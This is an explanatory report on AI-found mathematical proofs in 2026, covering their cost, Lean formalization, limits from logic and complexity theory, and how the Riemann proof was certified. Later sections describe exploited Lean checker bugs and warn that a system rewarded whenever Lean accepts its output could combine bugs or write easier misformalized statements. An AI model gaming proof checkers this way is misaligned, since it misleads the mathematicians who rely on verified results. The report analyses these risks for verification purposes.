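Other results cost far less. OpenAI's ten August results almost certainly cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. OpenAI gave the $2,000 figure and referred to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* also treats the figure as the total, though Willison took it as the cost of each result.

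| Work | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | "Millions of dollars" | Possibly the other problems and the formalization |
| OpenAI's ten August results | About $2,000 in total | Problems it failed to solve, writing the papers, formalization |
| Astra's single attempts at 68 Erdős conjectures | About $20,000, two solved | Earlier work on designing the test |
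| All of Astra's attempts at the same 68 | More than $220,000, five solved | Earlier work on designing the test |
| Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof | Not disclosed | Everything |

None of these figures is known to include the cost of training the model. OpenAI also priced the August results at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, although an internal version of Astra produced them.

The Erdős figures are the most useful because Epoch AI counted the failures. Astra made 14 successful attempts, some on the same problem. Each cost between $47 and $1,384, including the Lean proof, and together they cost at most about $5,400. Failed attempts therefore accounted for more than 97% of the $220,000. Including failures, each of the five solved problems cost $44,000 on average. If OpenAI's failures in August were as common and expensive, its ten results would have cost at least $80,000 instead of $2,000.

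A larger budget can sometimes turn a failure into a success. The three problems that Astra solved only outside the benchmark each cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit. But most of the extra spending produced nothing, so we can't assume that ten times the money would solve ten times as many problems.

Even less is known about how much computing the Riemann proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not said how much of Anthropic's computing he used. The blog is probably right that an ordinary subscription wouldn't have been enough, but it gives no figure either. Alpöge's timeline, as summarized by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, covers the 41 days from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. It doesn't include the number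 of agents or how long they ran.

Most of the expense of the proof would have come from working out what to write and from failed drafts, so its cost can't be estimated from its length. If a line of Lean takes about 15 tokens, writing 17 million lines once would take 255 million tokens, or about $13,000 at Astra's price.

A full account of the computing would also include earlier attempts. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

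### What formalization adds

Formalization can take more work than finding the proof, because a paper can cite a known theorem, while a Lean proof needs a version of that theorem that Lean has checked. This is the main reason OpenAI's unit-distance disproof needed about 67,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original. If someone adds the missing theorem to Mathlib, later proofs can reuse it.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimated how much human work the Navier–Stokes formalization replaced. He started from a 2005 rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours (40 × 20 × 166). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 66 person-years, about three times Szegedy's figure for the Kepler conjecture.

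Cook compared this with the 17 hours that Astra took and concluded that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 10,000. But the 132,800 hours are labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time for an unknown number of agents. A fair comparison would use money. One reader of Cook's post estimated, without giving a source, that the computing cost $1–2 million. If that is right, and a mathematician costs $100 an hour, the computing was about ten times cheaper. The factor of 20 was also Cook's guess, and people now have a much larger library than they did in 2005.

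Even so, the speedup is large. The work in Cook's estimate would take a team of 66 people a year if they could divide it evenly, which would be hard.

Formalization also lets others check the result with little computing. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all of the proof's 175,187 files had compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel had accepted every one. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the proof themselves, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

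The Next Web raises the concern that only organizations that can spend millions will be able to reproduce results like OpenAI's. This is true of finding a proof, but anyone with a suitable computer can check whether a Lean proof is valid. Few can test whether the same system would succeed again or how much it depended on human guidance.

### When more agents help

More agents help most when they can make separate attempts. In the earlier example, a network found a 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If 38,000 agents each made one attempt at the same time, they would find one proof on average in the time a single attempt takes. They would use as much computing in total as one agent making all the attempts in turn, but the wait would be 38,000 times shorter.

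This works only if the attempts differ, which is probably why OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches.

Adding agents also can't speed up steps that must be done in sequence. Suppose a search would take one agent 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are spent on steps that each need the previous step's result. If 100 agents split the other 900 hours evenly, that part takes 9 hours and the whole search takes 109. With 10,000 agents, the search still takes just over 100 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

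Several steps in OpenAI's run had to wait for earlier ones. The agents had to solve the Euler problem before OpenAI could give its solution to the Navier–Stokes groups. The Euler proof took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the groups had at most about 38 hours to use it. The groups also had to produce useful ideas before OpenAI could share them, and Astra could not formalize the proof until the agents had found it.

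The same limit applies on a smaller scale within each agent. A language model normally writes one token at a time, so at 41 tokens a second, a line of reasoning a million tokens long takes nearly seven hours. Faster chips would shorten that time, but more agents would not.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of runs on the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. A much smaller group might therefore have found the proof a few days later, or not at all. Such a comparison would show more about the value of extra computing than the total token count does.

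### Computing in place of experiment

For a mathematical proof, researchers must pay for and wait for computing instead of physical experiments. OpenAI went from a problem to a checked proof in less than five days without a laboratory. A company can also buy more computing to run attempts in parallel, which would not shorten a drug trial.

But computing alone doesn't necessarily determine how quickly proofs are found. Astra found some proofs for about $50 but failed on most of Bloom's conjectures after much more spending. Researchers usually know roughly how long a laboratory experiment will take, even if they don't know the result. Someone paying for a proof search often can't tell whether another $1,000 will be enough, or whether the model lacks an idea that no affordable search would find.

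The quality of the model may matter more than the length of the search. Only Astra solved any of the Erdős conjectures, although the other models had the same budget. OpenAI says it began its work on the Millennium problems partly because its new model had improved sharply. Training that model was itself a computational experiment, so although a proof search can run without experiments, the model improvements that make it succeed still depend on them.

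## What do logic and complexity theory rule out?

Logic rules out any general deadline after which a search can stop and conclude that no proof exists, and no improvement in AI will produce a method that works for every statement. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, suggests that even short proofs can be very hard to find. The limits from logic are proven, but many of those from complexity theory are still conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of this kind.

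### A search with no deadline

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, so a simple program can find every theorem that follows from a set of axioms. It generates every string of length one, then every string of length two, and so on, and runs a proof checker on each. If a statement has a proof, the program eventually finds it. If it has none, the program runs forever, and no matter how long it has run, an observer can't tell from the wait alone whether a proof is still to come.

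No computable formula can set an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof. If one existed, a search for a proof could stop at that limit. We could then solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and does the opposite of what H predicts. When D reads its own text, it stops if H predicts it won't and runs forever if H predicts it will, so H is wrong either way.

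With a computable limit on proof length, one could solve the halting problem in three steps:

1. Take any program P and write the formal statement "P stops". If P does stop, this has a proof, which simply lists everything P does until then.
2. Use the formula to calculate the greatest length the shortest proof could have.
3. Check every string up to that length. If one of them is a proof, P stops. If none is, P runs forever.

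Assuming only that the axioms never prove that a program stops when it doesn't, for any computable function, however fast it grows, some provable statements have no proof shorter than the function's value at their length.

### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from a similar argument. If the axioms could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it runs forever, the program that lists all proofs would eventually find one of those proofs, which would solve the halting problem. So some programs run forever even though the axioms can't prove that they do. In its modern form, the theorem covers any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel also showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

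Mathematicians can add an undecided statement to the axioms. The new system still leaves other statements undecided, but it proves more theorems and allows much shorter proofs of some old ones. Gödel announced a result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem, in 1936. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a version with a short proof in 1971.

No computable function limits how much adding an undecided statement A as an axiom can shorten proofs. For any statement X, "A or X" has a very short proof in the new system, because A is an axiom. The old system can prove "A or X" only if it can prove X from the assumption that A is false. No program can determine in general which statements follow from that assumption, because the old axioms and "not A" also form a consistent system that includes arithmetic. But if a computable function limited how much longer the old proofs could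 be than the new ones, a program could determine which statements follow by checking every old proof up to that length.

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of an inference that takes about a page to prove in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties of objects. It is also provable in the weaker first-order logic, but any proof in that logic would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

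A good new axiom could therefore help a prover more than any amount of computing. But deduction can't justify the axiom, because the existing axioms leave it undecided. Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians might accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. An axiom could gain support by simplifying proofs of results that people can also prove without it.

An AI system could collect this kind of evidence quickly, but it would have to guard against contradictions. A contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent axiom makes everything easy to prove, and training that rewarded only short proofs would favour such axioms. A long search that finds no contradiction is some evidence of consistency, but the next proof might still reveal one. The choice of axioms therefore depends partly on something like experiment, although it doesn't require a laboratory.

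### The Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver function shows how soon these limits can appear. It concerns Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine with *n* states has 2*n* rules, one for each combination of its current state and the symbol it is reading. Each rule either stops the machine or specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and eventually stops.

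Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could solve the halting problem for all *n*-state machines started on a blank tape by running each one for BB(*n*) steps. Any machine still running after that would never stop. So no program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*, and the function eventually outgrows every computable one.

The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but it took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge reduced the roughly 17 trillion possible tables of rules to about 180 million essentially different cases and wrote programs to recognize many kinds of endless behaviour. A contributor known as mxdys completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq.

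The sixth value is far harder to find. One six-state machine runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) before it stops. Another machine, which researchers call Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. It stops if it has ever reached more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody could prove it when people identified the machine in 2024. Like the Collatz conjecture, the question is easy to state and test but very hard to settle.

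For larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are not enough. One can build a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove this, because that would prove its own consistency. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB for machines of that size, because it could then prove that this machine runs forever by following it for that many steps.

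In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a Turing machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC can't settle. By 2023, other researchers had reduced the number of states to 748, and they have since made smaller machines. Nobody knows how few states such a machine can have. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC can't prove the value of even BB(20).

### Gödel's letter

Most mathematicians would be satisfied with a machine that found the proofs short enough to read. In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how many steps a machine needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. If the number grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, because one could choose an *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further.

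For a proof of 1,000 symbols, *n*² is a million steps, which a computer can do in far less than a second. Even if the proof language had only two symbols, there would be about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length to try.

Gödel's question is an early version of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check that quickly. Gödel's problem belongs to NP because the proof is the evidence, and a program can check it quickly.

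His problem is also NP-complete, so a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem in NP. One of these is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A program can turn any such formula into the statement that a suitable choice exists. If one exists, the statement has a short proof that gives the choice and checks it. If none exists, a sound system has no proof of the statement. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve satisfiability, and with it every problem in NP, because computer scientists showed in the 1970s that all of them can be translated into satisfiability.

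Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no program can solve every case of Gödel's problem quickly, but nobody has proved that they are. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. The conjecture compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, the determinant has efficient formulas, and the conjecture is that the permanent has none. Researchers have regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, but proving it doesn't settle the larger problem.

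### A theorem with no short proof

Certain theorems provably have no short proofs in some restricted proof systems. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n*. One such system, resolution, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "*x* or A" and "not *x* or B". To prove the principle in resolution, one assumes that every pigeon has a hole and that no two share one, then derives a contradiction. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps this takes must grow exponentially with *n*.

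Haken proved that the pigeonhole principle has no short proof in resolution, so a better neural network would not help a program that can only use resolution. But a person can prove the principle in a few lines by induction, and Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution also has a short proof if it may introduce new variables as abbreviations. Haken's result therefore supports the view that a discovery system needs good definitions as well as a good search. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, let alone for Lean.

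### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP are different, satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one much faster than trying every possibility. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, but a known algorithm takes only about 1.31ⁿ steps. Their conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is that for some fixed *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

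OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own the same day. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a less important factor, as 2 raised to the power of

*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly.

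*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods using an example with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules shared no switch, one could count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the counts, which is far quicker when there are many switches.

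The algorithm therefore changes the puzzle gradually. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. The total is then 5 − 2*T*, which is a true count only at *T* = 0. At *T* = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into parts with three settings and one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line with slope −2, so going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle. For larger puzzles, the line becomes a more complicated curve, and most of the work goes into finding enough information to reconstruct it.

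The disproof is probably correct, although experts had not finished checking it in early November. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, had not verified the argument but considered it "safe to assume" that the hypothesis was false.

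AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams (a long-time sceptic of the hypothesis) are helping to organize an independent review. They have said nobody should treat their participation as a certification. On 7 November, the news report *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still gave no verdict from them. Some research papers that month treated the hypothesis as false, while others, such as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), said only that the two companies "claim" to refute it.

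### What the disproof changes for proof search

Even if the disproof is correct, it will not make any real proof search faster. With *C* = 1 and a million variables, OpenAI's formula gives about 2 to the power of 710,000 steps, while the older algorithm takes about 2 to the power of 390,000. The real constant is probably much larger. Dias and Lima calculate that with *C* = 3, the general bound beats trying every choice only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, they calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

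Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that no algorithm in the broad class he studies, which includes Anthropic's, beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. His preprint relies on proofs he developed with Claude models, so it also needs independent checking. But the threshold is so high that even a large error would leave the algorithm impractical.

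The result also doesn't apply equally to every problem in NP. A problem must first be translated into 3-SAT, and the translation often adds variables. If *n* variables become *n* log *n*, the new bound grows faster than 2ⁿ and the advantage disappears. Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm therefore gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

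The post also mentions, as a consequence, that if a machine can guess an answer to a problem and check it in *T* steps, a search can find the answer in slightly less than exponential time in *T*. If checking a proof of *n* symbols took about *n* steps, this would give a slightly subexponential algorithm for Gödel's problem. If checking took even *n* log *n* steps, the result would no longer give a subexponential algorithm.

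Complexity theorists had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems can't be solved much faster. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results hold almost unchanged under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis rules out algorithms whose exponent is a smaller power of the input's length, such as *L*⁰·⁹⁹ instead of *L*, and OpenAI's algorithm doesn't reduce the exponent that much.

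But some questions are open again. Cluster editing asks for the fewest links one must add or remove to split a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. For more than a decade, the best algorithm took time that grew like 1.62ᵏ, where *k* is the number of changes needed, and ETH implied that no subexponential algorithm existed. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn a faster algorithm for 3-SAT into a faster one for this problem. This suggests some caution about limits on AI that rest on unproved conjectures, since an AI system seems to have removed one such limit.

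### Is the mathematics people want easier?

NP-completeness and Haken's theorem concern worst cases. A problem can be hard in general even if most cases people meet in practice are easy. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs to check chip designs with millions of variables. Mathematics might be similar if the theorems people care about tend to have short proofs once good definitions are in place.

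Barkeshli and colleagues make this idea more precise. They picture all provable statements as a network in which each deductive step links statements to others that follow from them. The network grows so fast that no machine can explore more than a tiny part of it. They describe human mathematics as a small ribbon inside this network. A prover that stayed near the ribbon could avoid most of the hard cases.

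Barkeshli and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the ribbon is easy to search. They think chance may have played a large role in shaping it, as it did in biological evolution. They also point out that people and machines both have limited computing power, so either can discover only what a feasible search can reach. This explains why people could find proofs of the known theorems, but we can infer little from it about theorems that nobody has proved.

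Questions people asked before knowing how hard they would be to answer are a better test. The Riemann hypothesis could have been undecidable, or its shortest proof could have been too long for any computer to store. Instead, Alpöge and Claude's proof is 17 million lines long, which is only about a gigabyte if a line averages 60 characters.

The known proof for another natural question is much longer. Can one colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour? In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, about 200,000 times the size of the Riemann proof on the same estimate. A shorter proof may exist, but there can be no general method for deciding whether to keep looking for one.

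The 63 conjectures on Bloom's list that Astra failed to settle are even harder to interpret, because a failed search doesn't show why it failed. Some may have short proofs that depend on an idea the model lacked, some may have only very long proofs, and others may be undecidable from the standard axioms.

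## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what must people still check?

When Lean accepts a proof, people know that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. They still have to check that the statement means what they intended, and they have to trust the software that checked the proof. They may also not understand why the theorem is true.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

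On 21 November 2026, the day after Alpöge released the proof, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it in a joint statement. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Mint quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Nobody had read its 17 million lines, so this confidence came from several checks that rule out different kinds of failure.

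The verifiers compiled all 175,187 files without errors, so every step follows logically and every theorem the files cite exists. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so the verifiers didn't have to examine any other library.

They also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in July 2025. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

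```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of the well-understood exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has one there. The condition `s ≠ 1` makes that value irrelevant.

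To know what Alpöge proved, a mathematician must read these three lines and the definitions they use, but not the proof. Two separate programs confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, according to unwire.hk's Chinese-language report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The statement was written at least 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the argument.

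Someone could also cheat by assuming the conclusion. Lean would compile these two lines without an error:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, however many files lie between them. The list also shows whether any part of the proof was left unfinished with `sorry`. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the five main theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, treat objects as equal when a chosen relation links them, and choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.

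Finally, the verifiers ran other checkers besides Lean's own kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. One of these, nanoda, is written in Rust. Another, lean4lean, accepted every file.

Lean files can contain programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean compiles them. A malicious tactic could interfere with the kernel, so the verifiers exported the proof as plain data containing no runnable code and gave it to the independent checkers.

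As of 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted every file separately but was still rechecking the complete export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report in Russian, adds that the completed checks found no errors. These checks also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of functions that number theorists study.

### Bugs in the checker

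In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, but it did not disprove the conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. People define an inductive type, such as a list, by giving rules for building it. A nested inductive type uses another type inside its own rules, as when a tree is defined as a point that holds a list of smaller trees.

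On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which meant that anyone could have used the bug to "prove" any statement. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of his report.

This was the second such bug in a week. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because it worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can arrange that has simpler ways to fake a proof. But exporting a proof doesn't protect against every bug. According to Lean's notes for 28 July, the bug behind the Collatz disproof worked even against comparator, a tool designed to check proofs that might be dishonest.

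The external checker nanoda did not have the same bug, so running both would have exposed the false disproof. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) has a screenshot of Lean marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's last theorem as checked. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new way of reviewing code.

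These cases show why several checkers are better than one, but also why we can't just multiply their error rates. If three checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a given false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a billion. But someone who looks for bugs can combine them, as Kumar did, and a system trained to get proofs accepted might do the same.

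Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs are a strong safeguard against programming mistakes, but they can't remove all doubt about the logic itself. If Lean's logic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for this logic never accepts a contradiction must therefore assume something the logic can't prove.

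The Riemann proof is very unlikely to depend on a bug. The developers had fixed both July kernel bugs almost four months before the proof appeared, and several quite different checkers accepted it. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 rather than −1 if 2 and 3 are natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 upwards). Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers chose 0 as the answer whenever the result would be negative. This causes no contradiction, but it means that the minus sign doesn't always have its usual meaning.

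Suppose someone asks whether two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. The answer is obviously no, but Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : ∃ a b : ℕ, a ≠ b ∧ a - b = 0 :=
  ⟨2, 3, by decide⟩
```

The first line states that there are different natural numbers `a` and `b` whose difference is 0. The second gives 2 and 3 as an example, and `decide` does the arithmetic. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't what the person asked. With ℤ (the integers) in place of ℕ, the statement would be false and Lean would reject the attempted proof.

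In a research problem, a misformalization like this can be hidden in a definition many files away from the theorem. It can also make a hard problem easy, so a system that tries many problems will succeed disproportionately often on the misformalized ones.

Suppose a company translates 1,000 open conjectures into Lean, and 50 of the translations contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. If its system proves 90% of these and 1% of the other 950, the company will announce about 55 successes, of which about 45 are worthless. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. If the system then trains on those 55 proofs, most of its training data will be arguments that depend on mistranslations, and it may get better at finding such arguments.

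Mistranslation matters less while a system such as AlphaProof is practising, because proving or refuting a mistranslated problem is still valid practice. It matters more if a system writes the formal statement as well as the proof and earns a reward whenever Lean accepts the result, because the system can then earn more by writing easier statements. One protection is to fix the statement before the search begins, as Mathlib had done for the Riemann hypothesis.

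### When the code and the paper disagree

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, a deliberately wrong proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1.

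When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof based on the true factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The compiled proof therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original argument was correct.

The researchers found similar differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it requires an extra derivative to reach the same kind of conclusion. The difference comes from summing an infinite series by another method.

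This difference probably does little harm, because the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order. Another difference is larger. In an argument about two possible solutions, the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities.

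Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code proves a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But the formalization doesn't guarantee that the individual arguments in the paper, which people will read and reuse, are correct.

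The researchers attribute such mismatches to how these systems work. A model uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward the model for preserving the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another.

They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical language is harder in general than the halting problem. Like the worst-case results in complexity theory, this doesn't show how often ordinary papers are hard to translate faithfully. Astra found each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in under four minutes when the researchers asked it to compare the paper with the code. Although they had told it where to look, the result suggests that models could do some of the checking.

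### Five physicists and one statement

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first part of the problem is to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, without approximations. OpenAI asked a committee of five outside physicists to assess the proof.

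The committee checked whether the formal statement in Lean matched the official problem, and on 10 November it said it was satisfied. Mint reports that it published the formalization, about a million lines long. The 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said they did "not claim to fully understand", remained unpublished.

The members could do this without following the proof, because Lean had checked the steps and they only had to judge what the code proved. But this was harder than for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib and fits on a few lines. A quantum theory exists if some mathematical object satisfies a long list of conditions, and the formal statement must express each one correctly. How much people must check therefore depends much more on how complicated the statement is than on how long the proof is.

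If there is no formal proof, people have to check the argument as well. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. Formalization can expose errors in such arguments. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a 940-page proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. About 90 people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed.

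That is nearly one false statement for every three pages, but some may be slips the author could correct. More seriously, the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it assumed what it was supposed to prove. A human referee might have taken months to find this flaw.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a written proof of more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets repeated the figure. On 23 November, he said this had been a joke, according to Techno-Science (2026). The Lean code was real, but Alpöge said it was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

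Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, written with Claude's help, that prove the same theorems as the original. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. At 40 lines a page, the original would fill 425,000 pages, the readable version 7,500 and the compact one 1,900.

So more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. Formal proofs suit this kind of editing because Lean can confirm after each change that the proof still works, whereas someone shortening a written proof might accidentally remove a necessary step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the compact version through several checkers and reported on 26 November that they had found no errors.

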